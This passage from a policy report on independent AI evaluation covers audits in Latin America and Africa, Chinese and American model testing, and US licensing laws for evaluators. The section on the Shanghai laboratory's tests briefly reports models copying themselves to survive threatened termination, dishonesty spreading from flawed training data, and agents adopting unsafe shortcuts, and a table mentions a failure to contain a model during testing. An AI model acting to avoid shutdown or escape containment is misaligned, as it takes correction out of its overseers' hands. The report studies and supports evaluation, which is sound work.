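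| Region | Published audits they describe | Related work |
|---|---|---|
| Latin America | Robot Laura in Brazilian hospitals; a system predicting teenage pregnancy in Argentina; court-ordered tests of facial recognition in Buenos Aires | More than a dozen assessments by GobLab, a Chilean university group; a document analysis in Colombia; two Eticas audits that nobody released |
| South Asia | Three academic audits of commercial face and speech recognition in India | A study of wage payments; Amnesty International's attempt to audit a welfare system |
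| Sub-Saharan Africa and Southeast Asia | None | Most of thirteen brief assessments by Eticas |
| Caribbean | None | None |

That makes six published audits. Reaching ten requires including unreleased audits or some of the related work. Counting each GobLab and Eticas assessment separately would take the total above thirty. Galdon Clavell and Magaard provide neither a full list nor a search method, so their range is a rough estimate. Even thirty would be very few for regions where most of the world's people live.

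Eticas has a commercial interest in the result because it sells audits. It also carried out much of the work it counts, and Galdon Clavell is president of the International Association of Algorithmic Auditors. If funders followed her advice, demand for Eticas's services would probably grow. She discloses all this, and critics can test the count by naming audits it missed.

### The Robot Laura audit

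Robot Laura warns hospital staff in Brazil when a patient is likely to deteriorate. By 2021 it had processed more than 8.6 million patient visits at 40 clinics and hospitals. The Inter-American Development Bank (IDB) commissioned Eticas to audit it and published the full report that year. Galdon Clavell and Magaard call the audit second-party in their text and third-party in a table. "Second-party" fits better, because the IDB hired the auditor and the developer supplied the data.

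The system uses a patient's last five sets of vital signs within 24 hours, including blood pressure and oxygen levels. It estimates the patient's risk of dying in hospital and raises an alert when that risk exceeds a threshold agreed with each hospital's doctors. Eticas interviewed developers and clinical staff, reviewed how the system handled personal data, and compared its predictions with outcomes in 2,874 records from one hospital in southern Brazil.

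The system was deliberately cautious. It predicted death for 31.2 percent of men, of whom 17.4 percent died, and for 26.2 percent of women, of whom 12.3 percent died. Extra alerts take up staff time but reduce the number of patients the system misses.

Among younger patients, the system performed worse for women than for men, a difference the averages did not show. Its predictions of death were correct 67.9 percent of the time for men aged 18 to 39, compared with 39.3 percent for women of that age. The audit also found that the system missed young women at risk disproportionately often. Lowering the alert threshold for young women would catch more of those at risk but also cause more false alarms.

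Eticas recommended warning staff about this weakness, adjusting the system and retesting it. The data came from only one hospital, so the figures for young women may rest on few deaths, and the other 39 sites could differ. Still, a hospital could not have learned any of this from a general benchmark. The audit required data on patients' outcomes and the developer's cooperation, but no access to a frontier model.

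Another Eticas audit shows why publication matters. It examined a Latin American government's system for predicting which children would enter a protection programme that separates them from their families. The system's developers reported a score of 0.94 out of 1 on a common measure of accuracy. About 3 in 1,000 children enter the programme. The system flags the 5 percent of children it rates at highest risk, and that group included 73 percent of those who entered. At these rates, it would flag 5,000 of 100,000 children, including about 220 of the 300 who enter the programme, so more than 95 percent of its alerts would be for children who do not enter it.

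Eticas delivered that report in March 2020, but the institutions that commissioned it never released it. Families, journalists and other auditors could not use the findings, and Eticas does not know whether anyone acted on them.

### Resources or demand

Each diagnosis could be right about the work it describes. Most of Adan and colleagues' cases are tests of models or benchmarks, while Eticas audits systems in use.

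Each would also expect different results if funders changed what they provide:

| Test | Expected result if resources are the main shortage | Expected result if demand is the main shortage |
|---|---|---|
| Funders require and pay for audits but offer no extra access or computing power | Few local teams can do the work, and foreign firms win the contracts | Local teams form and win contracts within a few years |
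| Teams receive several years of model access and computing power, but nobody has to hire them | They repeat tests on new models and publish more | They write more benchmarks, while audits of systems in use remain rare |
| Researchers ask why past projects ended | Credits or access ran out | Nobody commissioned further work or acted on the findings |

A development bank could run the first test by requiring audits in half of its AI projects, chosen at random. The third test is cheaper, and Adan and colleagues already plan to interview practitioners in Africa.

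There is evidence of both a shortage of computing power and a shortage of demand. Many of the 20 practitioners interviewed for Dias's report considered computing power a major obstacle, and Adan and colleagues cite a United Nations estimate that only 5 percent of Africa's AI specialists have enough of it. As for demand, one of Dias's interviewees said that the companies doing this work in the Global South are mainly those with international clients, because of rules such as the EU's AI Act. Schwab and colleagues surveyed twenty jurisdictions and found very few laws that create work for outside evaluators.

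Some failures don't fit either diagnosis neatly. Amnesty International had money and expertise when it tried to audit a welfare system in the Indian state of Telangana, but it was refused access. A legal duty to admit auditors would have helped where more computers would not. But legal requirements don't always produce audits. New York City requires employers to audit the software they use in hiring, yet a study cited by Galdon Clavell and Magaard found that fewer than 5 percent of the employers covered had published an audit.

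On balance, Eticas's diagnosis better explains the lack of hospital and welfare system audits, which need only modest computing power. Adan and colleagues' diagnosis explains more about frontier evaluation, which depends on access that developers control.

### Longer funding and renewable access

Adan and colleagues want governments and international bodies to fund institutions in Africa for several years, and want those institutions to have their own computing power and the authority to set priorities. According to their study, Kenya's AI institute has a permanent team and a multi-year mandate, but no documented computing power of its own.

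Most of the money would probably go on salaries. Computing for Sunbird's experiments would have cost at most about $10,000, less than most specialists earn in a year. Broader benchmarking costs more. Dias reports that Stanford University's test of 30 language models cost about $38,000 in access fees for the closed models and used 19,500 GPU hours for the open ones. Sunbird used less than a 170th of those hours, and evaluators would have to repeat much of the broader work as new models appeared.

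Steady jobs would also help keep trained people, who often leave for better-paid work in richer countries. The main danger of a long grant is that the evaluator comes to depend on one donor instead of a company. Adan and colleagues count a grant as the evaluator's own resource while it lasts, but the donor still decides whether to renew it. Grants from several donors that end at different times, or a levy on developers, would reduce that risk.

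Giving evaluators renewable access to models would cost companies less than paying an institution's staff. An agreement could run for three years, require six months' notice before access ends, and bar the company from vetoing findings. The company could also keep older versions available so evaluators could repeat their tests. Adan and colleagues also want access to a model's internals where a test needs it, which would require stronger security.

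Companies that signed the EU's Code of Practice could also give a team in Kampala the free post-release access that the Code requires. But this would not oblige anyone to act on the team's findings.

### The Partnership on AI's five strategies

Dias addresses governments more than funders, and recommends that each country:

- decide which risks and systems to check, based on a national assessment of AI risks;
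- choose suitable methods, such as tests, audits or certification;
- build skills, computing power and funding;
- set criteria through laws, guidance or technical standards;
- cooperate with other countries.

These strategies cover both diagnoses but don't include guidance on which problem a government with little money should tackle first. Dias comes closest to offering it in her conclusion, where she advises such countries to concentrate on critical uses, such as health care and finance, and on checking how organisations manage AI. Such checks are cheap but limited. Certification under ISO/IEC 42001, the main international standard for managing AI, covers an organisation's procedures, and Galdon Clavell and Magaard point out that it does not cover how a system behaves. A certified hospital could still be unaware that most of its alerts for young women were false.

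The report is more useful on obstacles that money alone won't remove. One Kenyan research organisation had to use expensive technical methods to test AI safety without breaching data protection laws. Dias argues that removing names and other identifying details could have protected privacy just as well for far less money. A government can fix this by changing its law. Making evaluation compulsory is harder, because the EU's rules for foreign companies have already provoked tariff threats, which a poorer country could less easily withstand.

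Dias's findings are not fully independent confirmation of Eticas's argument, since she thanks Galdon Clavell and another member of Eticas for their contributions.

### Evaluation as a condition of grants

Funders can require evaluation in their contracts without waiting for a law. Galdon Clavell and Magaard estimate that about a dozen institutions provide most of the $350 million to $600 million a year dedicated to AI in development projects. As far as they know, none of the major funders makes independent evaluation a binding condition of funding.

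Some funders support evaluation voluntarily. The Center for Global Development's *Cutting Through the Noise* describes a programme with OpenAI that gives eight nonprofits money and technical help to build AI products and test evaluation methods. The paper recommends that funders invest in shared standards, service providers, open software and research. These would make evaluation easier, but a nonprofit with a weak product could still skip it.

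Galdon Clavell and Magaard propose five conditions for grants, loans and government contracts:

- independent evaluation in proportion to the system's power over people, paid for from the project's budget;
- a focus on effects on people, with local communities and experts involved;
- checks on AI risk in the funder's existing vetting and reviews;
- an agreement to publish, signed before anyone knows the findings;
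- spending on open tools that work with any company's model.

If funders set aside even 3 percent of their spending on AI, they would have $10.5 million to $18 million a year. At an assumed $100,000 per audit, that would pay for 105 to 180 audits annually, many times the number Eticas counted in a decade. A small pilot of a farming chatbot might need only a brief assessment, leaving more money for auditing systems that score children or hospital patients.

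Medical research provides some evidence that funders and publishers can change behaviour in this way. In 2005 leading journals began requiring researchers to register trials before publication. Among large, publicly funded heart trials, the share with positive results fell from 57 percent before compulsory registration to 8 percent afterwards. Other changes may have contributed, but registration makes it harder to hide a failed trial or change its goal once the results are in.

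Grant conditions also have weaknesses. A funder that wants its project to look successful may choose a lenient auditor, so a separate body should choose the auditor. The conditions wouldn't cover systems that governments or companies pay for themselves. They could also send most of the work to established foreign firms, including Eticas. Eticas found willing developers for its own assessments in Africa and Asia, but Galdon Clavell and Magaard note that those who followed the advice gained no certificate, contract or extra funding.

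A partnership announced in May 2026 would be a good place to try these conditions. Anthropic and the Gates Foundation committed $200 million in grants, model credits and technical support for health, education and economic mobility in low- and middle-income countries. Galdon Clavell and Magaard welcome the money but worry that many services will depend on one company's model and benchmarks, and may struggle when the credits end. The foundation could require independent audits and pay for them in cash, so that the auditors would not also depend on Anthropic's credits. It could also require a local organisation to lead each audit, with a more experienced foreign firm advising it.

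## China's evaluators and the barriers between rival states

China is not a member of the international network, although its companies build some of the strongest open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. China's own evaluators test American models as well as Chinese ones. American and British institutes also test Chinese models, mostly without cooperation between the two sides.

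### Who tests models in China

Shanghai AI Laboratory, a government-backed research institute, publishes long technical evaluations of other organisations' models. The first version of its main report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), covered seven dangers, from hacking to models that copy themselves. The laboratory also builds the Intern series of models, so it competes with some of the companies whose models it tests.

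Concordia AI, which ran the biological and chemical tests for that report, describes itself as an independent social enterprise. It also runs a platform that monitors models from 15 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, for hacking, biological, chemical and loss-of-control risks. In *10 key insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring*, Concordia presents the platform as China's first to focus on catastrophic risks and criticizes developers' self-assessments for lacking common methods and independent verification.

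Concordia also works closely with Z.ai, a Beijing developer that publishes open-weight models. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) sets out how companies should assess a model before publishing its weights. Five of its eight contributors work for Concordia and three for Z.ai. The framework's short profile of Concordia names no funders, so readers cannot tell from it whether the two organisations have financial ties.

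Most of the other evaluators belong to the Chinese state or depend on it for money. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, July 2026) reports a state-led effort to build a safety benchmark covering problems such as data leaks and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact). Researchers at the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, several of whom also work at the state's Chinese Academy of Sciences, published a broader benchmark of frontier risks, *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026).

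The China AI Safety and Development Association, which launched in February 2025, is China's closest equivalent to the foreign AI institutes. It is more a coalition of existing research bodies than a laboratory, so members such as Shanghai AI Laboratory do most of the testing.

### Thirteen models tested in Shanghai

In February 2026, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu et al., 2026) updated the Shanghai laboratory's work on five of the seven dangers. The researchers tested eight Chinese and five American models, all available by the end of January. The American models were GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4 and the small open-weight Gemma 3.

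To test hacking ability, the team first gave the models capture-the-flag challenges from CyBench, an existing public benchmark. It then used 32 simulated environments, 17 of them new, to test whether the models could carry out a whole attack alone.

The models quickly solved easy and medium capture-the-flag challenges but consistently failed those that required long planning or complex reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code). They tended to succeed on the first attempt or not at all, because they were poor at correcting their own mistakes. Models have since improved, and by July the Chinese model Kimi K3 could complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in one of ten attempts.

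The other four subjects produced these findings:

- **Persuasion.** Newer reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, were much better than earlier models at changing opinions. A training method reduced the shift in the opinions of the models they tried to persuade by up to 62 percent.
- **Deception.** When only 1 to 5 percent of a model's additional training data was flawed, the model became dishonest on unrelated subjects too.
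- **AI research without human control.** Agents that built up their own memory and tools picked up unsafe shortcuts. Reminders to behave safely gave only superficial protection.
- **Self-replication.** The team tested whether models would copy themselves to other machines when threatened with termination, and identified dangerous ways in which they acted to survive.

Liu and colleagues chose the models partly to compare open with closed ones and reasoning models with standard ones, but 13 models are too few to separate the effects of these features. Four of the five reasoning models are closed, and only one of the seven open models is a reasoning model. If reasoning models looked more dangerous, the cause could be their reasoning or something else that closed models share. Nationality also overlaps with openness, since four of the five American models are closed and six of the eight Chinese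 ones are open.

The update also left out biology and chemistry, so it cannot show whether the newer Chinese models give more help with weapons than those tested in 2025.

### What the American centre measured

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, began publishing evaluations of Chinese models in September 2025. It compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones and found that DeepSeek's lagged in performance, cost, security and adoption, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. It also measured censorship, and in December CAISI (2025) scored Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking on how many Chinese Communist Party talking points it agreed with.

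The evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro in spring 2026 explains its method most fully. CAISI (2026) ran nine benchmarks in five fields, then treated the models like students sitting an exam. Each model has an ability and each task a difficulty, and the chance of success depends on the difference:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

CAISI fitted these values to all the results at once and scaled the abilities so that 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, a difference of 460 points, which multiplies the odds by 10^(460/400), or about 14. On a task that DeepSeek V4 solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 percent of the time.

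By this measure DeepSeek V4 was about eight months behind the frontier. The benchmarks in DeepSeek's own report had suggested about two. The choice of tests explains much of the difference:

| Benchmark | Who can see the tasks | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | Anyone | 90% | 96% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | Anyone | 97% | 100% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | Anyone | 74% | 81% |
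| ARC-AGI-2 semi-private (abstract puzzles) | A few outsiders | 46% | 79% |
| PortBench (translating programs) | CAISI | 44% | 78% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | Anyone | 32% (estimated from a sample) | 71% |

DeepSeek V4 did much worse on the two tests that its developer was least likely to have trained it on, so its scores on public tests may overstate its ability. But familiarity with the questions cannot be the whole explanation, because the largest gap is on the hacking benchmark, which is public. CAISI also fixed its list of benchmarks before it saw the results, so it is harder to accuse of picking tests that DeepSeek would fail.

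British results provide a partial check on CAISI's. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts DeepSeek V4 and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind closed models at hacking. CAISI's eight-month estimate covers all five fields, so the two don't conflict. For hacking alone, CAISI found GLM-5.2 about equal to a Claude model released four months earlier, which is within the British range.

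CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) also examined safeguards. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious hacking requests, but it never refused in ten tasks that involved building a working attack. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often than American ones.

CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers from downloaded weights, whereas the American models had all the filters their developers add for the public. The comparison is fair for judging which model a criminal would choose. CAISI acknowledges that a customer of Z.ai's online service might see more refusals.

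The Shanghai laboratory and CAISI therefore overlap mainly on hacking, where both have used CyBench. Otherwise, the laboratory focused on how models from both countries could cause harm, while CAISI wanted to know how far China was behind and whether Chinese models were safe to adopt.

The American government made political use of the first results. MeriTalk's *CAISI report finds American AI dominates, DeepSeek lags* quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presenting them as an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI". The effect on Chinese developers is harder to judge. Five weeks after the GLM-5.2 report, Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of its next model on safety grounds. It said the model had improved at hacking faster than expected, and there is no known link between the delay and CAISI's findings.

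### Outside testing before release

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues knew of no Chinese model that outsiders had tested before its release. GLM-5.3, which was delayed, is the best candidate to be the first.

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and held back the weights for two weeks of further safety work. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that selected security partners got access in controlled environments. According to Tse and colleagues, these partners evaluated the model before Z.ai widened access, and Z.ai published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that Gabriel Wagner of Concordia told Reuters he knew of no Chinese developer that had previously given safety publicly as a reason for delaying weights.

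For an open-weight model, the release that matters most is publishing the weights, because the developer cannot take them back. By that definition, outside partners tested a Chinese model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, before release. But the evidence comes from Z.ai and a framework it helped write, and neither identifies the partners. They may have spent more time using GLM-5.3 to find flaws in their own software than checking whether it was safe to publish. The only outside testers identified on Z.ai's model page, *GLM-5.3*, ran capability benchmarks.

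British and American officials tested another Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, between its launch on 16 July and the planned publication of its weights by 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published on 23 July, found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. Moonshot then had at most four days to respond before its deadline. The institutes could run only some of their tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model, and they do not explain how they got access.

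The January finding is therefore out of date for the release of weights. But there is still no known case of a named outsider testing a Chinese model for safety before anyone could use it, then publishing the results.

Published safety results are also rare. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 releases by nine Chinese developers from 2021 to September 2026, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). SemiAnalysis could find published safety results for only 31 of them, nine of which had results by launch. The companies may have tested more models privately. Counting releases gives a minor variant the same weight as a flagship model, so the share for the most capable models could be higher.

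Tse and colleagues' framework would not necessarily change this. It calls for the most intensive testing, including a third-party audit, when an open-weight model exceeds the best closed models. By CAISI's overall measure, neither DeepSeek V4 nor GLM-5.2 came close to the best closed models. But GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 percent on CyberGym, a test of finding known software flaws, slightly ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Whether the framework required an audit of GLM-5.3 would depend on which benchmark Z.ai chose.

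In another respect, the framework is stricter than CAISI's practice. Tse and colleagues want evaluators to retrain an open-weight model to do harm, as a criminal could, and then measure what it can do. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 with its built-in safeguards intact and describes the results as a lower bound on possible misuse.

### Laws that keep evaluators out

Both countries have laws that could stop a rival's evaluator from getting deeper access. Brundage and colleagues point to China's Cybersecurity Law, which requires companies to store personal information and "important data" in China. Sending such data abroad requires a security assessment and government approval.

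If Alibaba invited METR to study how people misuse one of its models, METR could not simply copy the records of users' conversations to California, because they would contain personal information. METR's staff might be able to read the records in China, but they would need excellent Chinese and an understanding of how Alibaba makes decisions. Brundage and colleagues list language, culture and political sensitivity as barriers.

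American law restricts access in the other direction. Export controls can block transfers of AI technology to what the government calls "countries of concern". If OpenAI let Shanghai AI Laboratory test an unreleased model without safeguards, that access could count as a transfer, even if no copy left OpenAI's servers. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) reviews foreign investments for national security risks. It could stop a Chinese organisation from buying a stake in an American evaluator that holds confidential information about frontier models.

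Public weights avoid most of these problems. CAISI downloaded DeepSeek V4 and GLM-5.2 and ran them on its own machines, so the Chinese developers could not refuse access or watch the tests. Chinese evaluators cannot do the same with the strongest American models, which are closed. According to Axios, the Trump administration appeared in August to be considering ways to regulate open models, which could also limit this kind of testing.

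### Whether a state's evaluator can be credible abroad

Chinese officials have reason to distrust a report from the US Department of Commerce, as American officials do with one from Shanghai. Two useful tests of an evaluator are whether it publishes findings that its own government or partners would not welcome, and whether a sceptic can repeat its work. Formal independence is a poor test because the British institute would fail it too.

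| Evaluator | Main tie | Unwelcome finding it has published | How far a rival could repeat its tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Part of the US Department of Commerce | DeepSeek V4 was cheaper than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks | Public benchmarks on public weights, but not PortBench |
| UK AI Security Institute | Part of a British ministry; needs American consent for early access | Its own failure to contain Mythos 5 during a test | Public benchmarks, but not tests on unreleased models |
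| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Government backing; builds its own models | Strong open models, which include most of the Chinese ones it tested, make risk assessment more urgent | CyBench on the open models |
| Concordia AI | Joint work with Z.ai and Shanghai AI Laboratory | A few harmful training examples can undo an open-weight model's safety training | Its advice on testing can be checked against published research |

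CAISI's finding on cost is the strongest evidence in the table because it reverses one of the centre's 2025 criticisms of DeepSeek. The Shanghai laboratory risks less by warning about open models in general than it would by publishing a damaging result about a named Chinese company.

An honest evaluator can still mislead readers through its choice of what to test and publish. Brundage and colleagues note that governments seldom publish their assessments, so readers cannot tell whether CAISI judges unreleased American models as severely as it judges DeepSeek's. Users also have good reason to want to know whether a model repeats a government's views, but CAISI's score for Communist Party talking points covers only one government. CAISI could apply the same method to the positions of several governments, including its own, and to models from every country.

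The Chinese bodies have a similar gap. A state-led benchmark that covers hallucinations and data leaks but not political censorship would omit something foreign users care about. Each side can still learn from the other's hacking tests without accepting the other's list of harms.

### Testing the same model in both countries

In September 2026 the US and Chinese governments agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents (ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026)). They also planned a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", due to meet by November (Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026)). The incident channel would give officials a place to arrange joint testing of models, though it does not itself commit them to any.

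Evaluators in rival states have informal contacts to build on. Concordia and the Californian evaluator FAR.AI jointly hosted a workshop on open-weight models in Shanghai in 2026. Results from rival countries can also agree. On ExploitBench, which tests whether models can build working attacks, Z.ai lists scores of 24.4 percent for GLM-5.2 and 32.2 percent for Kimi K3, while the British and American institutes reported 24 and 32 percent. However, Z.ai's notes on this benchmark describe only how it ran GLM-5.3, so it may have taken the other two scores from somebody else, which would make the match weaker evidence of agreement.

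The easiest trial would use a model with public weights, because CAISI and Shanghai AI Laboratory could each run it on their own machines without sending confidential data across a border. They could agree on the tasks, scoring, tools and amount of computing for each attempt. Each would then submit its results to a third party before seeing the other's.

They would also need to decide in advance how large a gap between their results would matter. CTF-Archive-Diamond has 285 challenges. If a model's true success rate is 32 percent and the two runs are independent, chance alone could produce a gap of up to about 1.96 × √(2 × 0.32 × 0.68 / 285), or 8 percentage points. A larger gap would justify comparing the records task by task.

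Testing one American and one Chinese model would also help to reveal national bias. Suppose the evaluators measured how often each model refused harmful requests and got these invented results:

| | Shanghai's result | CAISI's result | Advantage from the home evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese model | 60% | 50% | 10 points |
| American model | 55% | 62% | 7 points |

On average, each model scores 8.5 points higher with its home evaluator. If Shanghai merely scored all answers more strictly, its results would be lower for both models and the two differences would cancel out. A home advantage wouldn't prove dishonesty, though, because each team may write better prompts in its own language. Running every task in both English and Chinese would help separate the effect of language from bias.

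The trial would be less suitable for biological weapons, since exchanging questions could spread dangerous knowledge. The two sides could keep their questions secret and exchange only total scores, but then neither could check whether the other's questions were good. Each might also hold back its best methods for drawing out a model's abilities, particularly in hacking, so even if their results agreed, both could have missed the worst a model can do.

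For closed models, both sides could send their tests to the developer's servers through a supervised computer hosted by a third country such as Singapore. The developer would keep the weights, and the host country could check that both sides ran the agreed tasks. Chinese staff would probably still need American permission to use an unreleased American model, wherever the computer was.

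## American licensing laws and proposals for pooled funding

California, Connecticut and Illinois passed laws on AI evaluators in 2026, and Congress is considering a national scheme. Most of these measures concern independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that a government licenses or designates to check AI systems against set criteria. The table's entries for Connecticut and Illinois are based on a survey of American legislation by Kalkar and colleagues.

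| Measure | Status | Who licenses evaluators | Who must be evaluated | Start | Could a foreign evaluator qualify? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Signed 9 September 2026 | Government Operations Agency | Nobody | Rules due by 1 January 2028 | Apparently; no nationality or location test |
| California AB 1405 | Signed 9 September 2026 | The same agency keeps a register | Nobody, but auditors must register | 1 January 2029 | Apparently; the official digest mentions no such test |
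| Connecticut HB 5222 | Enacted May 2026 | Department of Consumer Protection, up to five IVOs | Nobody; companies volunteer | Pilot, no date given | Unclear |
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted July 2026 | Nobody | Large frontier developers, every year | 2028 | Possibly, if competent and financially independent of developers |
| Federal FRONTIER Act | Introduced July 2026, not law | Department of Commerce | Very large frontier developers, at least every six months | A year after the first suitable IVO gets a licence | Possibly; no nationality test in the July text |

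Virginia has also commissioned a study of IVOs, and a bill in Ohio would create a voluntary licence.

### Licences without customers in California

GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the enacted text of California's main law. The law gives the state agency until 2028 to decide how organisations apply, what qualifies them and when they lose the designation. This deadline applies to the agency, not to applicants, as Kalkar and colleagues describe it. Applicants must show technical expertise, explain their methods and manage conflicts of interest. The company under assessment may pay the IVO at market rates, as long as payment does not depend on the result.

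The law explicitly allows developers to build and sell AI without an audit. Their main legal incentive to get one is modest. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed a recognised standard counts as relevant evidence but doesn't settle the case. Connecticut similarly offers verified companies "evidentiary support" in civil cases.

An earlier version of the Californian bill went further and would have created a state commission on AI standards and safety, according to the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026). LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026) records seven senators voting against the bill in January and none against the final version in August. Lawmakers evidently found it easier to agree on who may evaluate AI models than on requiring evaluations.

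AB 1405 regulates the auditors themselves. The official digest, included in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), describes a public register, annual fees and a way to report misconduct. From 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered" AI audit without registering. SB 813 uses that term for checks on the controls a company needs to comply with state law, so a university in Nairobi could presumably keep testing public models without registering in California.

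An earlier draft of AB 1405 barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit. The version that passed is weaker, barring them from seeking or accepting such a job only while the audit is under way. An auditor who hopes to work for a developer could therefore write a favorable report and apply as soon as the audit ends.

### Compulsory evaluation in Illinois and Congress

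Unlike California, Illinois requires large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year of how they assess catastrophic risks, but does not license the auditors. A developer could use METR, a large accountancy firm or any other auditor that meets the law's requirements for competence and financial independence.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as introduced in July, would create an official in the Department of Commerce to license IVOs. A developer would have to hire a licensed IVO if it had revenue above $5 billion and had spent at least $10 billion on AI development over the previous three years. Smaller developers, above $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in spending, would need only a yearly audit of whether they followed their own safety plans, and the auditor would not need a licence.

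The IVO would examine the developer's safety plan, management, monitoring and safeguards, including for models used internally. It would have a right of access to unredacted records, staff and systems. At least every six months it would report to the department and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not withhold or soften a bad report. If the IVO found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model. These powers would meet Gyges's objection that a developer can withdraw whatever authority it gives its evaluators.

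A shortage of evaluators would delay the scheme, because developers' duty to use an IVO begins a year after Commerce first licenses one that can take on a client. If the department took its full 180 days to write the rules and issued a licence immediately after, the first developers would need an IVO about 18 months after the bill became law. If nobody qualified, the duty would never begin. The exemption in the EU's Code of Practice has a similar weakness.

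The House sent the bill to two committees on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). That version would have stopped states from imposing new auditing duties on frontier developers, and the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the Illinois law among its targets. Its co-sponsor Lori Trahan has since revised the bill. "The strongest AI bills yet" (Transformer, December 2026) reports that the revised version would not override stronger state laws. If that holds, Illinois's auditing duty could take effect in 2028 whether or not Congress passes the bill.

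### A larger market that stays American

None of the texts reserves the work for Americans. The federal bill defines an IVO as an organisation operating in "interstate or foreign commerce", so Apollo Research in London could apply. A foreign applicant might have an advantage, because applicants would have to show independence from the AI industry. A team in São Paulo with no investors, former colleagues or donated credits from California could do that more easily than some of the evaluators that developers now use.

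The work itself would still favour evaluators in the United States. Most of the developers large enough to need an IVO are American, and the most revealing evidence is in their offices. If six companies qualified and each assessment occupied six specialists, the size of METR's team at Anthropic, the assessments would need 36 people, roughly a tenth of the few hundred specialists in Brundage and colleagues' January estimate. Higher American salaries could also draw specialists from institutes in London, Paris and Nairobi, at least until training caught up with demand.

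The federal definition of catastrophic risk would limit demand too. It covers a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes over $1 billion in damage, through weapons, autonomous crime or a model that escapes control, so developers would have little legal reason to pay for tests of mobile money fraud in Kiswahili. Kalkar and colleagues also want IVOs to examine AI in schools, workplaces and public services. All four belong to the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, so they may have a professional interest in a broader market.

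Regulators abroad would learn less than American ones. The Commerce Department and the US Attorney General could read the full assessment, and state attorneys general could request it. A Kenyan or Australian regulator would see only the public version, after the developer had the chance to remove trade secrets and anything affecting national security. Licensed IVOs would also be immune from most American lawsuits over catastrophes involving models they had assessed, so people harmed in another country might be unable to sue in an American court over an assessment they had relied on.

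Subcontracting is the most realistic way for newcomers to take part. A licensed IVO could give part of an assessment to a specialist organisation, which would have to meet the same rules on expertise, conflicts and confidentiality. A Kenyan team could write fraud tasks for a licensed American firm without judging a whole company. But the American firm would remain responsible for the report and would probably decide what to do with the results. In Adan and colleagues' terms, the Kenyans would have content authority without framework authority, much as they did in the 2025 joint tests.

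### How mutual recognition would work

Mutual recognition would let an evaluator qualify once and work in several places. Each authority would accept the other's accreditation for the same kind of work, as accreditation bodies for ordinary testing laboratories already do. Suppose Kenya passes its AI bill and accredits a Nairobi team to test how well models resist requests to commit fraud. California could recognise that accreditation in five steps:

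1. The two authorities agree on what an evaluator must be able to do, and limit the agreement to tests of fraud.
2. Each inspects how the other examines applicants, investigates complaints and withdraws accreditation.
3. Evaluators from both places test the same model, whose weaknesses the authorities know and the evaluators do not.
4. If the results are good enough, each authority adds the other's accredited evaluators to its own list.
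5. Each promises to report suspensions within days, and they repeat the inspections and the blind test every few years.

The third step matters most, because evaluators in Nairobi and Sacramento can have the same paperwork but differ in the quality of their testing. Kalkar and colleagues recommend blind tests of this kind for individual evaluators, following the practice of forensic laboratories. They would also limit designations to defined kinds of work, so that a body qualified to assess AI tutors could not automatically assess hacking. This limit would also make recognition safer, because California could trust Kenya's judgement on fraud without accepting it on pathogens.

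Under SB 813, the agency must, where practicable, align its criteria with existing professional standards and let organisations reuse audits and reports prepared for "substantially similar requirements" elsewhere. An evaluator that had satisfied the European AI Office might therefore be able to reuse some of its paperwork. The clause doesn't mention foreign regulators, though, and it covers documents prepared for them more clearly than decisions they have made. The federal bill is stricter. It would require every IVO to get a licence from the Department of Commerce, and its licensing provisions make no allowance for a foreign licence.

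Mutual recognition has two risks. If one country accredits almost anybody, weak evaluators will apply there and use its approval abroad, so each authority needs a right to stop recognising the other. And if American evaluators are bigger and better known, recognition may mostly help them enter foreign markets. Kenyan banks could then hire a firm with a Californian designation while the Nairobi team found no American clients.

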